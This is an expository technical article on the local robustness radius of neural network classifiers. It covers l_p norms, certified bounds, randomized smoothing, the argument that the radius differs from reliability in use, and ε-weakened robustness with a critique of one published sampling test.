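# Limits of the local robustness radius as a measure of how reliable a neural network classifier is

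## What the robustness radius measures

The robustness radius of a classifier at a given input is the radius of the largest ball around that input in which the classifier's label stays the same. Researchers report it, or a bound on it, as a sign of how much a network can be trusted, since a large radius means that no small change to the input will alter the label. The measure grew out of the discovery in 2013 that image classifiers with excellent test scores can give wrong answers after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers disagree about whether the radius can also be used to predict how often a system will fail in ordinary use.

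### Inputs, distances and balls

A classifier is a function that takes an input of n numbers, its coordinates, and returns one label from a fixed list. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has a red, green and blue value at each pixel, so n = 3,072 and the image is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The points where the output switches from one label to another form the decision boundary.

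A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The l_1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the l_2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. If three coordinates change by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2 and the rest don't change, the change measures 0.5 in l_1, 0.3 in l_2 and 0.2 in l_∞. The symbol l_p covers all of these norms. A ball is the set of points within a given distance of an input. Only the l_2 ball is round, and the l_∞ ball is a cube.

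*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls a network locally robust at an input, for a distance r, if every point within r of the input gets the same label as the input. The robustness radius is the largest r for which this holds, and the ball of that size is the safe ball. The radius is also the distance from the input to the decision boundary, so any larger ball around the input contains at least one point with a different label. Other authors call the radius the maximum safe radius or the minimum adversarial distortion.

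An adversarial example is a misclassified input close to a correctly classified one. The safe ball of a correctly classified input contains no adversarial examples, provided that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. Huang and colleagues also prove that the radius is always greater than zero if the network's scores vary continuously and the top label scores strictly higher than every other, so only the size of the ball is unknown at such an input.

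The safe region is the whole connected set of points around the input that the classifier labels correctly, whatever its shape. The safe ball lies inside this region and touches its edge at the point nearest the input. A single close stretch of boundary therefore determines the radius, however far the region extends in other directions.

### The one case with a formula

A linear classifier with two labels multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight, adds the results and an offset b, and picks the label by the sign of the total, w·x + b. Its decision boundary is flat. In l_2, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, point out, the radius is the perpendicular distance from x to that flat surface. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the version for any norm:

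l_p radius = |w·x + b| / (l_q norm of w), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The l_q norm is the dual of the l_p norm. The l_2 norm is its own dual, and the l_1 and l_∞ norms are duals of each other. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality. A change d to the input changes w·x + b by w·d, which is at most the l_p norm of d times the l_q norm of w in absolute value. Reaching the boundary requires a change of size |w·x + b|, so the l_p norm of d must be at least |w·x + b| divided by the l_q norm of w. In the best direction, a change of exactly that size reaches the boundary.

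For example, a linear classifier might have n = 3,072 weights, all equal to 1, and an input x for which |w·x + b| = 55.4. The l_2 norm of w is the square root of 3,072, about 55.4, so the l_2 radius is 1.0. The l_1 norm of w is 3,072, so the l_∞ radius is 0.018. The l_∞ norm of w is 1, so the l_1 radius is 55.4. Shifting every coordinate by 0.018 towards the boundary attains all three radii. Because these radii differ by a factor of up to 3,072 for the same input, a radius means very little unless its norm is stated.

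A robustness radius can shrink when converted from one norm to another. For an input with n coordinates, a change of size s in l_∞ can have an l_2 length of up to s times the square root of n. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), an attacker limited to 0.05 per coordinate can produce changes with an l_2 length of roughly 0.19 to 0.26, so proofs of safety up to an l_2 radius of 0.05 or 0.15 do not fully cover that attacker.

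Radii can also be confusing because papers use different pixel scales. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many papers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. The l_∞ radius of 0.018 above is on the 0 to 1 scale. On the 0 to 255 scale it is 4.6, so a shift of four levels in every value does not change the label, but a shift of five can. The notation "2/255" means two levels, or 0.0078 on the 0 to 1 scale.

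Real networks are not linear, but the linear case still helps explain how they behave. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave in a largely linear way. In the worked case, no coordinate moves by more than 0.018, but the 3,072 movements add up to 55.4. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned the formula into a search procedure that replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

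### Bounds, and certified accuracy

No such formula exists for a deep network, and because exact computation is so expensive, most published figures are bounds.

An attack gives an upper bound on the radius by searching for adversarial examples. If it finds one at distance 0.03, the radius is at most 0.03, though a better search might find a nearer one. A certified lower bound is a distance within which there is provably no adversarial example. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives a lower bound that extends the linear formula. For each rival class, the winning score's lead is divided by the most that lead can shrink per unit of distance, known as a Lipschitz constant. No adversarial example lies closer than the smallest of these ratios. For a linear classifier, the Lipschitz constant is the dual norm of the weights, and the bound is exact.

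The guarantee holds only if the rate is a true maximum. Weng and colleagues estimate it from sampled points and call the resulting score CLEVER. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) reports that the score can be too high when a network's gradients are uninformative, so it is an estimate, not a certificate. In some cases the two kinds of bound meet. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues constructed adversarial examples and proved that no others lay closer to the original inputs. They used these examples to show that one form of adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to raise its error as much as possible, increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example by a factor of 4.2.

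Each bound concerns one input. To describe a whole classifier, researchers usually fix a radius in advance and report certified accuracy, the share of test points that are correctly labeled and proven safe within that radius. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, a verifier proves 600 of them safe at 2/255, and an attack at the same radius succeeds on 200 others. Certified accuracy is 60% and accuracy under attack is 70%. The true share of correct and safe images lies between the two, because the remaining 100 were neither proven safe nor successfully attacked. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy.

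### How a distance became a measure

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying whether networks behave smoothly near their training images, not trying to grade classifiers. They posed the problem of finding the smallest change, measured in l_2, that makes the network output a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. They called the exact problem hard and solved it approximately. For every network and every sample they examined, they found an adversarial example that a person could scarcely tell from the original. They also tabulated the average distortion needed to reduce a network's accuracy to zero, which is an early form of the robustness radius.

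Two years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined a classifier's robustness at a point as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They defined its overall robustness as the average of that size over the data, relative to the length of each input. Their comparison of search methods showed that the estimate depends on the method used. For one small network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their own search gave an average of 0.20, while a faster, cruder attack gave 1.0, which would make the network seem five times as robust.

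Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, criticised researchers for testing their defences with the same attack they had trained against. In their experiments, a network trained on one attack's examples looked more robust when measured with that attack, but no better when measured with their own method. They proposed treating the robustness radius, the l_∞ distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example, as a property of the network, independent of any attack, and summarising it with two statistics. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose radius is at or below a threshold, which they set at 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs, so a smaller value is worse. As Weng and colleagues later pointed out, they could compute only upper bounds on these distances. The definition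 is still in use, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the robustness radius as widely adopted in work on certified classifiers.

### Why reliability is a different quantity

Reliability is the probability that a system gives a correct output under its stated conditions of use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency, adopts an international definition along these lines, in which an item performs as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write the chance of failure on the next input as

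λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use.

The definition of the radius has no term like Op(x) for how often an input occurs in use. The radius can be computed from the network and a single input, without knowing how common such an input is or how likely any particular change to it is. If the same network is installed in a daylit car park and in a dark tunnel, its radius at any given image is the same in both places, but its failure rate may differ greatly.

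The radius also does not depend on the true label. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that labels every input "dogs". No change to any input alters its output, so its radius is infinite everywhere, even though it misclassifies every cat. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only points that the classifier labels correctly, but it still does not measure frequencies in use.

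The table that Szegedy and colleagues published already showed a milder version of the mismatch. They trained three linear classifiers on MNIST with increasingly heavy penalties on large weights. As the penalty increased, the average distortion needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14, and test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% to 20%. A small network with a test error of 1.64% needed a distortion of only 0.058. Ranking these models by distortion would therefore put the least accurate one first. However, the distortions are upper bounds for a handful of simple models, and test error is only a proxy for failure in use.

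The robustness radius is still related to reliability. ISO (2025), the international standards body, treats robustness as one component of reliability in a draft standard on statistical testing of neural networks. The draft uses a separate term, "stability", for output that does not vary under specified perturbations, which is closer to what the radius measures. A radius can also limit the failure rate under two conditions. If the test images are representative of those the system will receive, and no disturbance changes any coordinate by more than 2/255, then a certified accuracy of 60% at that radius means a failure rate of at most 40%, apart from sampling error. Both conditions depend on where the system is used, so analyzing the network alone cannot establish them.

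### Three objections and three positions

Huang and colleagues make the most direct case against using the radius to judge reliability. Their first objection is that safe balls are too small to matter in practice, because a raindrop on the lens or a change of light often moves the input outside them. Their second is that in high dimension the ball can leave out nearly all of the safe region. Their third is that the radius depends heavily on where the test point lies, so a point near the edge of a large safe region gets a small radius. They add that the largest safe ball is very hard to compute, so existing methods give only lower bounds on its radius.

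One proposed remedy is to tolerate some errors inside the ball. The misclassified share is the fraction of the ball, by volume or under a stated noise distribution, that the classifier labels wrongly. Probabilistic robustness is one minus that share. A network has ε-weakened robustness at an input if the misclassified share of the ball around that input is below a chosen tolerance ε.

Defenders of the radius hold that the distance to the nearest error is the right thing to measure, especially when someone may be looking for that error. Those who side with Huang and colleagues would instead measure the share of perturbations that the classifier gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues hold that neither number is very informative about reliability unless inputs are weighted by how often they occur.

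## The case for judging a classifier by its radius

People who defend the radius usually start from security. An attacker who wants to get a malicious file past a malware filter searches for a change that works, rather than changing the file at random, and needs only one. How small a part of the ball such changes occupy does not matter to the attacker, as long as the search can find one.

### Searching for errors and sampling for them

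A system that fails once in a billion random trials is very hard to tell from one that never fails. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find one. The table shows the consequences for a network that misclassifies one billionth of the ball around every input.

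| | Random change within the ball | Attacker who can choose any change within the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on one input | 0.000000001 | 1 |
| Expected failures in a million inputs | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a million inputs | 0.1% | 100% |

The right-hand column assumes that the attacker's search always succeeds. Guessing at random would take about a billion tries per input, but most attackers use the network's gradients, which show the direction in which the scores change fastest. The linear classifier from the previous section has 3,072 weights, all equal to 1, and a total of 55.4. If noise adds an independent random amount between −0.29 and 0.29 to every coordinate, the additions mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of only 9.3, so it moves the total past the boundary about once in a billion times. An attacker can cross the boundary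 in one step by shifting every coordinate by slightly more than 0.018 in the same direction, which is about a sixteenth of the largest change the noise can make to any one coordinate.

Defenders of the radius prefer proofs to tests because a certified lower bound on the radius rules out every attack inside the ball, including those that nobody has invented yet. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, point out that a test that finds ten failing inputs shows that at least ten exist, while security requires an upper limit on the number. The arms race between attacks and defences also supports the preference for proofs. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, recount how researchers answered single-step attacks with adversarial training, which led others to develop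 multi-step attacks, and how the cycle continued through later defences. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) proposed better verification tools as the way to end it.

Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to systems that nobody attacks. They argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system fail, that is strong evidence that unforeseen random events will not either.

### Why nobody has to guess the noise

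Anyone who measures a misclassified share must first decide which changes are likely. For a correctly classified input with radius r, let P_D be the chance that a change drawn from a distribution D produces a wrong label. If D only produces changes smaller than r, then P_D is zero, whatever the shape of D. In a ball larger than r, some distribution makes P_D equal to 1, namely the one that always picks the same adversarial example. Over all distributions confined to a ball of radius R, then,

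largest possible P_D = 0 if R < r, and 1 if R > r,

provided that the true label does not change within the ball. The radius is the size up to which the distribution can be ignored. *RRISE* (2026), which concerns faster ways of estimating certified radii, describes such guarantees as holding for any perturbation, "no matter its source".

The certificate covers only changes that stay inside the ball, and common kinds of noise have no upper limit. If a change leaves the ball with probability q, the certificate still guarantees that the failure rate at that input is at most q. In high dimension, q can rise sharply with a small increase in noise. With 3,072 coordinates and an l_2 radius of 1.0, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.017 per coordinate almost never leaves the ball, but at 0.019 it almost always does. Defenders therefore need to know the size of the noise, though not its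 distribution within the ball.

Some certificates are themselves based on random noise. Randomized smoothing replaces a network with a vote among its answers to many noisy copies of the input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ per coordinate, and the winning label has a probability p_A above one half, then the smoothed classifier's l_2 radius is at least

σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the bound is 1.16. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, the bound does not depend on the network's architecture, and it covers every change within the l_2 ball even though the noise in the procedure is Gaussian. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network. It also holds only with high probability, because p_A has to be estimated from samples.

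### A number with a fixed meaning

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) calls the local robustness radius the "maximum safe radius" and treats it as an absolute limit within which every input is safe. In one of its examples, an l_2 change of 0.88 to an image changes a traffic-sign network's output from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight", so the radius at that image is at most 0.88.

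One method computes the radius as a game in which one player chooses a part of the image and the other changes pixels in that part. If both players try to reach an adversarial example by the shortest route, the best result equals the radius, up to an error that depends on how finely the method divides the input space. One search algorithm lowers an upper bound while another raises a lower bound, so a user can stop at any time with an interval that contains the radius. To describe a whole network, the method averages the radius over the test data.

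Researchers have since extended the measure. Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, use the radius of the largest safe ball to quantify several kinds of risk, including inputs that leave a network unsure but would not confuse a person. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* applies the radius to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It defines the radius as the size of the smallest change that pushes a chosen performance measure below a set level, such as 90% of pixels correct. For ordinary classifiers, the same paper sets the radius to zero wherever the network mislabels the original input, so that stable mistakes don't count as robustness. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, treat finding the radius as a common use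 of verification tools, which narrow it down by checking one distance after another.

Two radii can be compared directly if they use the same norm and input scale. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies greatly with the random seed, so showing that one training method is better than another takes more than one network from each. Cullen and colleagues write that a radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know the data, because all of the other samples might lie within that distance, or none of them.

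### Checks by third parties

Outsiders can also check claims about the radius. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool themselves, with networks and questions in standard file formats. For example, a tool might have to determine whether any image within a stated distance of a handwritten digit gets a different label. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. When tools give different answers, the tool that reports a violation has to supply the adversarial example, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment.

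Claims of safety are harder to check because no single run of the network can confirm them. Under the competition's rules, a false claim of safety can go unpunished if no other tool finds a counterexample. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) partly addresses this problem by constructing test cases that are robust at a known radius, so examiners know the right answer before they run a tool.

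Rounding also limits what a proof can establish. Proofs usually assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round at each step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines the resulting gap between verified and deployed networks. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial example extremely close to the boundary may be valid on one computer but not on another.

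### Can a whole network be robust?

Izza and Marques-Silva (2025), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, object to treating a network as certified because individual inputs are certified. Any classifier that assigns more than one label to real-valued inputs has a decision boundary, and points on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. So no such classifier can keep its label constant within a fixed distance of every possible input, however small the distance.

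The paper's simplest example has one coordinate and five training points, all of which the classifier labels correctly. The classifier switches labels at about 0.6946, and the nearest training point, at 0.7, has a radius of 0.0054. A researcher who checked only the training points would declare the classifier robust at any distance below 0.0054, yet an input at the switch point has a radius of zero. The paper also reports a search of five image networks for pairs of nearby inputs with different labels. The search found such pairs in three networks, at distances down to 0.001, and ran out of time on the other two.

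They conclude that competition results showing networks to be robust are "necessarily incorrect". This is too strong for results about single inputs, because a proof that the label stays constant within 0.005 of 0.7 remains true whatever the label is at 0.6946. Their argument does refute the claim that a whole network is robust because a sample of test points passed.

Defenders of the radius can reply that a boundary has to lie somewhere, and that it does harm only where real inputs fall near it. They can also let the classifier abstain near the boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva answer that a distribution inferred from a tiny fraction of all inputs may be wrong, and that an unlikely input is still possible. This answer is strongest when an attacker can submit any input. If the attacker can only make small changes to ordinary inputs, certificates at representative test points are much more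 informative.

Izza and Marques-Silva still see a use for verification tools in explaining a classifier's answers. A tool can repeatedly check for adversarial examples while holding some pixels fixed, and so find a set of pixels that is enough to change the label when altered.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues point out that even if the proof is correct, the certified ball may surround a wrong answer, because an attacker may already have altered the input. Certified accuracy does not solve this problem, since computing it requires true labels, which researchers have for their test images but a system in use does not have for the inputs it receives.

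Geometry provides a partial reply. Suppose an attacker moves a correctly classified input by a distance a and obtains a wrong label. The original input has a different label and lies at distance a from the altered one, so the radius at the altered input is at most a. If the certified radius of a received input is larger than the greatest distance an attacker could have moved it, the attack cannot have changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate keeps the label constant against an attacker with a known limit, but they object that the label may have been wrong to begin with and that real attackers need not respect the limit. They allow that a small radius might serve as a rough warning about a single input, but regard this as a heuristic without theoretical backing.

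Attackers can also make changes that the norm measures badly. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can alter many pixel values by large amounts, although a person sees the same object. Carlini and colleagues concede that l_p balls are a highly limited model of real threats, but they judge, without proving it, that a network which fails against small l_p changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. On this view, a small radius is evidence that a network is unreliable, but a large radius does not show that it is reliable. Their argument is less convincing where attackers cannot adjust each coordinate freely. Goodfellow and Papernot had earlier acknowledged that researchers use small balls because people agree on the label inside them, and that the true region of constant label is probably larger and less regular.

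Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, since knowing where no adversarial examples lie narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Their broader worry is "security theater", in which people hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other precautions. They agree that partial protection is still protection, but expect overconfidence to undo much of the benefit. They support this prediction about people's behavior mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees. The risk of overconfidence is a reason to describe certificates more carefully, but it does not affect whether a certificate is correct.

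### What follows about reliability

A certified accuracy of C limits the failure rate in use to 1 − C if, as in the previous section, the test inputs are representative and no disturbance leaves the certified ball. If a disturbance leaves the ball with probability q, the limit becomes

failure rate ≤ (1 − C) + q.

If C is 60% and q is 5%, the failure rate is at most 45%, apart from sampling error. The bound holds even if an attacker chooses every change inside the ball.

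The actual failure rate may be far below this bound. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), which certifies a classifier of toxic text, calls certification "a conservative worst-case guarantee, not a claim about typical behavior". An input without a certificate may keep its label under almost every change. The network in the table has a certified accuracy of zero for this ball, so the bound on its failure rate is 100%, but it fails only once in a billion random changes.

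Ranking networks by certified accuracy therefore means ranking them by the highest failure rate that the proofs don't rule out. A network with a certified accuracy of 60% may fail more often in ordinary use than one with 40%. Only experiments can show whether networks with larger radii fail less often in practice, or whether adversarial training also reduces errors under random noise.

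## The case for measuring the share of perturbations that fail

Researchers who prefer the misclassified share think it is misleading to score a network at zero when it fails only once in a billion random changes, because that failure rate would satisfy almost any engineering standard. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) argue that for many applications it is enough to know the chance of failure is small. They cite suggestions that road safety standards for self-driving cars should specify low failure rates for the parts that recognize objects.

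Huang and colleagues add an argument from learning theory. A learning algorithm can only approximate the concept it is trained on, so some errors always remain. They regard adversarial examples as such errors, and conclude that requiring a ball to contain none is often too severe. However, the work they cite for this concerns realistic inputs, not every point in a ball, and errors can exist without lying close to every test image. Their empirical evidence is stronger. They cite an ImageNet network for which more than 90% of the regions tested were unsafe at a radius of 2/255, so a verifier using that radius would return the same result, unsafe, for nearly every image.

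A yes-or-no verdict can also hide differences between networks. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that a verifier gives the same answer for a network with one small pocket of errors as for one with errors throughout the region.

### Defining a tolerable share

For a ball of radius R around a test input, the misclassified share is

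share(R) = volume of the misclassified points in the ball / volume of the ball.

ε-weakened robustness requires share(R) to be below ε, so with ε = 0.001 fewer than one point in a thousand may get a wrong label. The ε-weakened radius is the largest R that meets this condition. If the inputs are discrete, as stored images are, the share is calculated by counting points instead of measuring volume.

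As ε shrinks towards zero, the ε-weakened radius shrinks towards the robustness radius, except in degenerate cases where labels tie. This is because every adversarial example at which the wrong label scores strictly highest adds at least a little to the misclassified volume. Huang and colleagues prove that if a network's scores vary continuously, each such example has a small neighbourhood of other adversarial examples.

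A user can also decide which errors matter. A self-driving car will probably still avoid a car it mistakes for a truck, but it may not avoid one it mistakes for a plane. Huang and colleagues therefore allow a set of acceptable labels. For one image of a car, accepting "truck" as well as "car" clearly enlarged the ε-weakened radius, and the risk of any other label stayed below 0.001 up to an l_∞ radius of 42.21 on the 0 to 255 scale. The robustness radius could use the same set of labels, but it would not grow if the nearest error already had an unacceptable label.

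### When the share matters for security

Baluta and colleagues show that the distance to the nearest error can lead to the wrong choice in randomized smoothing, though they accept that it looks like the only number that matters when an attacker needs just one error. The vote in randomized smoothing depends on how many noisy copies of the input the network classifies correctly, not on this distance.

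Suppose that network A has its nearest error at an l_2 distance of 0.5 from an image but mislabels 60% of noisy copies, and network B has its nearest error at 0.1 but mislabels only 5%. A's radius is five times larger, but after smoothing A can mislabel the image, while B labels it correctly. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 per coordinate, the smoothed B has a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.95), or 0.82. An engineer who plans to smooth a network should therefore choose the one with the smaller misclassified share, because it will have a larger certified radius. This argument doesn't apply to networks used without smoothing.

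In the version of *ε-weakened Robustness* presented in 2022 at ISSTA, a conference on software testing, Huang and colleagues also use the measure to build a defence. They describe it as resisting perturbation with perturbation, and report that the defence makes networks much harder to attack while keeping their accuracy on unaltered data.

### From estimating the share to training for it

Plain sampling is a slow way to measure a very small share of failing perturbations. Huang and colleagues trace one alternative to Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar, who in 2019 applied multilevel splitting to neural networks. This technique estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking the event into a series of less rare steps.

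A simple version starts with 1,000 random points in the ball and ranks them by how far the correct label's score leads the next best. It keeps the 100 points with the smallest lead, copies them to make 1,000, and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that raises the lead above the largest among those 100. The new points are spread over roughly the tenth of the ball where the lead is smallest, and the procedure repeats within that tenth. If the lead falls to zero after nine rounds, the estimated share is 0.1 multiplied by itself nine times, or one in a billion. Each round may take thousands of runs of the network, but plain sampling would need billions. However, Huang and colleagues point out that the estimate has no formal guarantee. If the copies never reach an isolated pocket of errors, the estimate will be too low.

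To get a guarantee, Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO to decide whether the share of failing perturbations is below a threshold θ, which is easier than estimating the share. The user chooses a margin η and an error probability δ. If the share is at most θ, PROVERO returns yes with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share is above θ + η, it returns no with probability at least 1 − δ. Between θ and θ + η, it may return either.

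Answering the easier question takes much less computation. For a threshold of 0.1, a margin of 0.001 and an error probability of 0.01, Baluta and colleagues calculate that the standard way of estimating the share needs over 55 million samples. Running them through a 152-layer network would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor. PROVERO varies the margins it tests as it runs, so it can stop early when the share is far from the threshold. Baluta and colleagues report that it handles large networks within an hour.

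Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, extends the idea from testing to training with probabilistically robust learning, which aims to balance average and worst-case performance. Suppose a trainer makes 1,000 perturbed copies of an image and computes the network's loss, a measure of its error, on each. Training on random noise would reduce the average loss, and adversarial training would reduce the largest. A probabilistically robust method with a tolerance of 1% would reduce the loss that only the ten worst copies exceed. The network can then fail on a few very difficult perturbations instead of losing accuracy elsewhere to get them right.

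### How Huang and colleagues find the radius

Their method draws random points from a ball, tests whether the share that fail is below ε, and searches for the largest ball that passes.

Drawing points evenly from an l_∞ ball is easy, because each coordinate can move independently by a random amount between −R and R. For an l_2 ball, Huang and colleagues draw a Gaussian value for every coordinate, which gives an unbiased direction, and then scale the result to a random length chosen so that the points fill the ball evenly. Drawing points from the surrounding cube and discarding those outside the ball would be inefficient, because in high dimension nearly all of them fall outside. For an l_1 ball, they sort random numbers between 0 and R, use the gaps between neighbours as the sizes of the changes, and choose each sign at random.

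The test runs the network on N such points and counts the correct answers. If the count reaches a critical value, the ball passes. The program stops once the result is certain, so a ball with many wrong answers takes little time to test.

The program finds the radius by repeatedly halving a range that initially runs from 0 to some upper limit. At each step, it tests the ball whose radius is the midpoint of the range. If that ball passes, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. In most of the reported timings, one search took about twelve times as long as one test, which is consistent with about twelve halvings.

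### Why the method relies on sampling

Allowing some errors does not make an exact answer easier to compute in the worst case. A question is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Whether a ball contains an adversarial example is such a question, because one example is enough evidence. The class PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether at least half of all true-or-false assignments make a logical formula true. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding ε-weakened robustness is PP-complete when the set of inputs is countable, so it is as hard as any problem in PP.

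The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs a certain label exactly when the input makes the formula true. A method for deciding whether more than half of the inputs get that label would therefore also decide whether more than half of the possible truth assignments satisfy the formula. Because every problem in NP also belongs to PP, the relaxed question is at least as hard in the worst case as asking whether any adversarial example exists.

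Computing the exact share is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Huang and colleagues present the PP result as an improvement on this, but the improvement is small. A method that could decide exactly whether the share is below any chosen ε could also find the share, by trying ε = 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. For a ball of a million possible images, about 20 tests would be enough.

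These results do not apply to sampling, because sampling is allowed to be imprecise. It sometimes gives a wrong answer, and it cannot reliably separate shares that are very close together, though most users do not need it to. Telling a share of 0.0009 from one of 0.001, with a 0.1% chance of error in each direction, takes about 3.6 million samples. Telling a share exactly at the threshold from one slightly above it could take any number of samples, because the number needed grows as the gap shrinks.

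### A correct test, and an error in the published one

The simplest valid test allows no failures at all. If the true share is s, the chance that N independent samples all get the right label is

(1 − s)^N.

If a network misclassifies a share s of the points in a ball, the probability that it classifies N random points from the ball correctly is (1 − s)^N. For s = 0.001 and N = 6,905, this is just under 0.001. A tester who finds no mistakes on 6,905 random points can therefore exclude a misclassified share of 0.001 or more at 99.9% confidence. If the share were that large, the ball would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing the test. Marzari and colleagues use the same formula to choose their sample sizes.

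The formula does not include the input dimension n, so a ball with 3,072 dimensions needs the same 6,905 samples as a ball with three, although each run of a larger network takes longer. This independence from dimension is the main practical advantage of the share over the radius.

However, the test is so strict that a network with a true share of 0.0001, ten times better than required, passes only half the time. A tester can make it more forgiving by taking more samples and allowing a few failures, as Huang and colleagues do. They use a normal approximation to decide how many failures to allow, which requires the standard deviation of a single outcome. For an outcome that is right with probability p, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), but their 2021 preprint uses the variance, p(1 − p), instead.

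The slip matters most when ε is small. With ε = 0.001 and both error probabilities at their default of 0.001, the variance is about 0.001 and the standard deviation about 0.032. The preprint's formulas require 8,991 samples. If exactly 0.001 of the ball is misclassified, a tester should expect about nine failures. The tester would need to see far fewer than nine to be confident that the share is lower, but the formulas subtract a margin of only 0.3 of a failure, so the classifier passes with up to eight.

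At that threshold, the test would wrongly pass the ball about 46% of the time, rather than the promised 0.1%. An exact calculation shows that with 8,991 samples, the test meets the 0.1% limit only if it allows no failures. This criticism applies to the formulas in the 2021 preprint and may not apply to those in the version presented at ISSTA in 2022.

The measurements in the preprint can still be used with a correction. With eight failures in 8,991 samples, a tester can rule out a failure share above about 0.0024 at 99.9% confidence. If the experiments followed the printed formulas, "0.001-robust" means that the share is probably below 0.0024. A search makes about a dozen such tests, so its overall chance of error is somewhat higher than a single test's.

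### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues first compared the two kinds of radius on a small convolutional network with 7,154 neurons. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, and measured perturbations in the l_∞ norm on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Most of the radii that the verification tool ERAN could certify were below 2. When they allowed up to 0.1% of perturbations to be misclassified, 70% of the test points passed at a radius of 18.49.

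The comparison exaggerates the gap, because ERAN's figures are lower bounds and the true radii may be larger. But the gap is probably real. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which attacks at a radius of 8 succeeded on almost every image for the most popular CIFAR-10 networks. If the small network is no more robust than those, most of its balls of radius 18.49 contain adversarial examples, even though random sampling almost never finds one.

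The linear classifier described earlier, in which random changes mostly cancel out, has a similar gap. Its l_∞ robustness radius is 4.6 on this scale, but its 0.001-weakened radius is about 143, ignoring the limits of the pixel scale.

Huang and colleagues reported no certified radii for larger networks, because verification tools don't work well on networks of that size. On ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer network, fewer than 1% of random changes within a radius of 12.75 caused an error for more than 90% of test points. Within a radius of 76.5, at least 20% of changes caused an error for 75% of test points. The share of changes that caused an error tended to stay small up to some radius and then rise steeply. Raising the tolerance for this share from 1% to 20% increased the average radius on ResNet18 only from 59.47 to 73.49.

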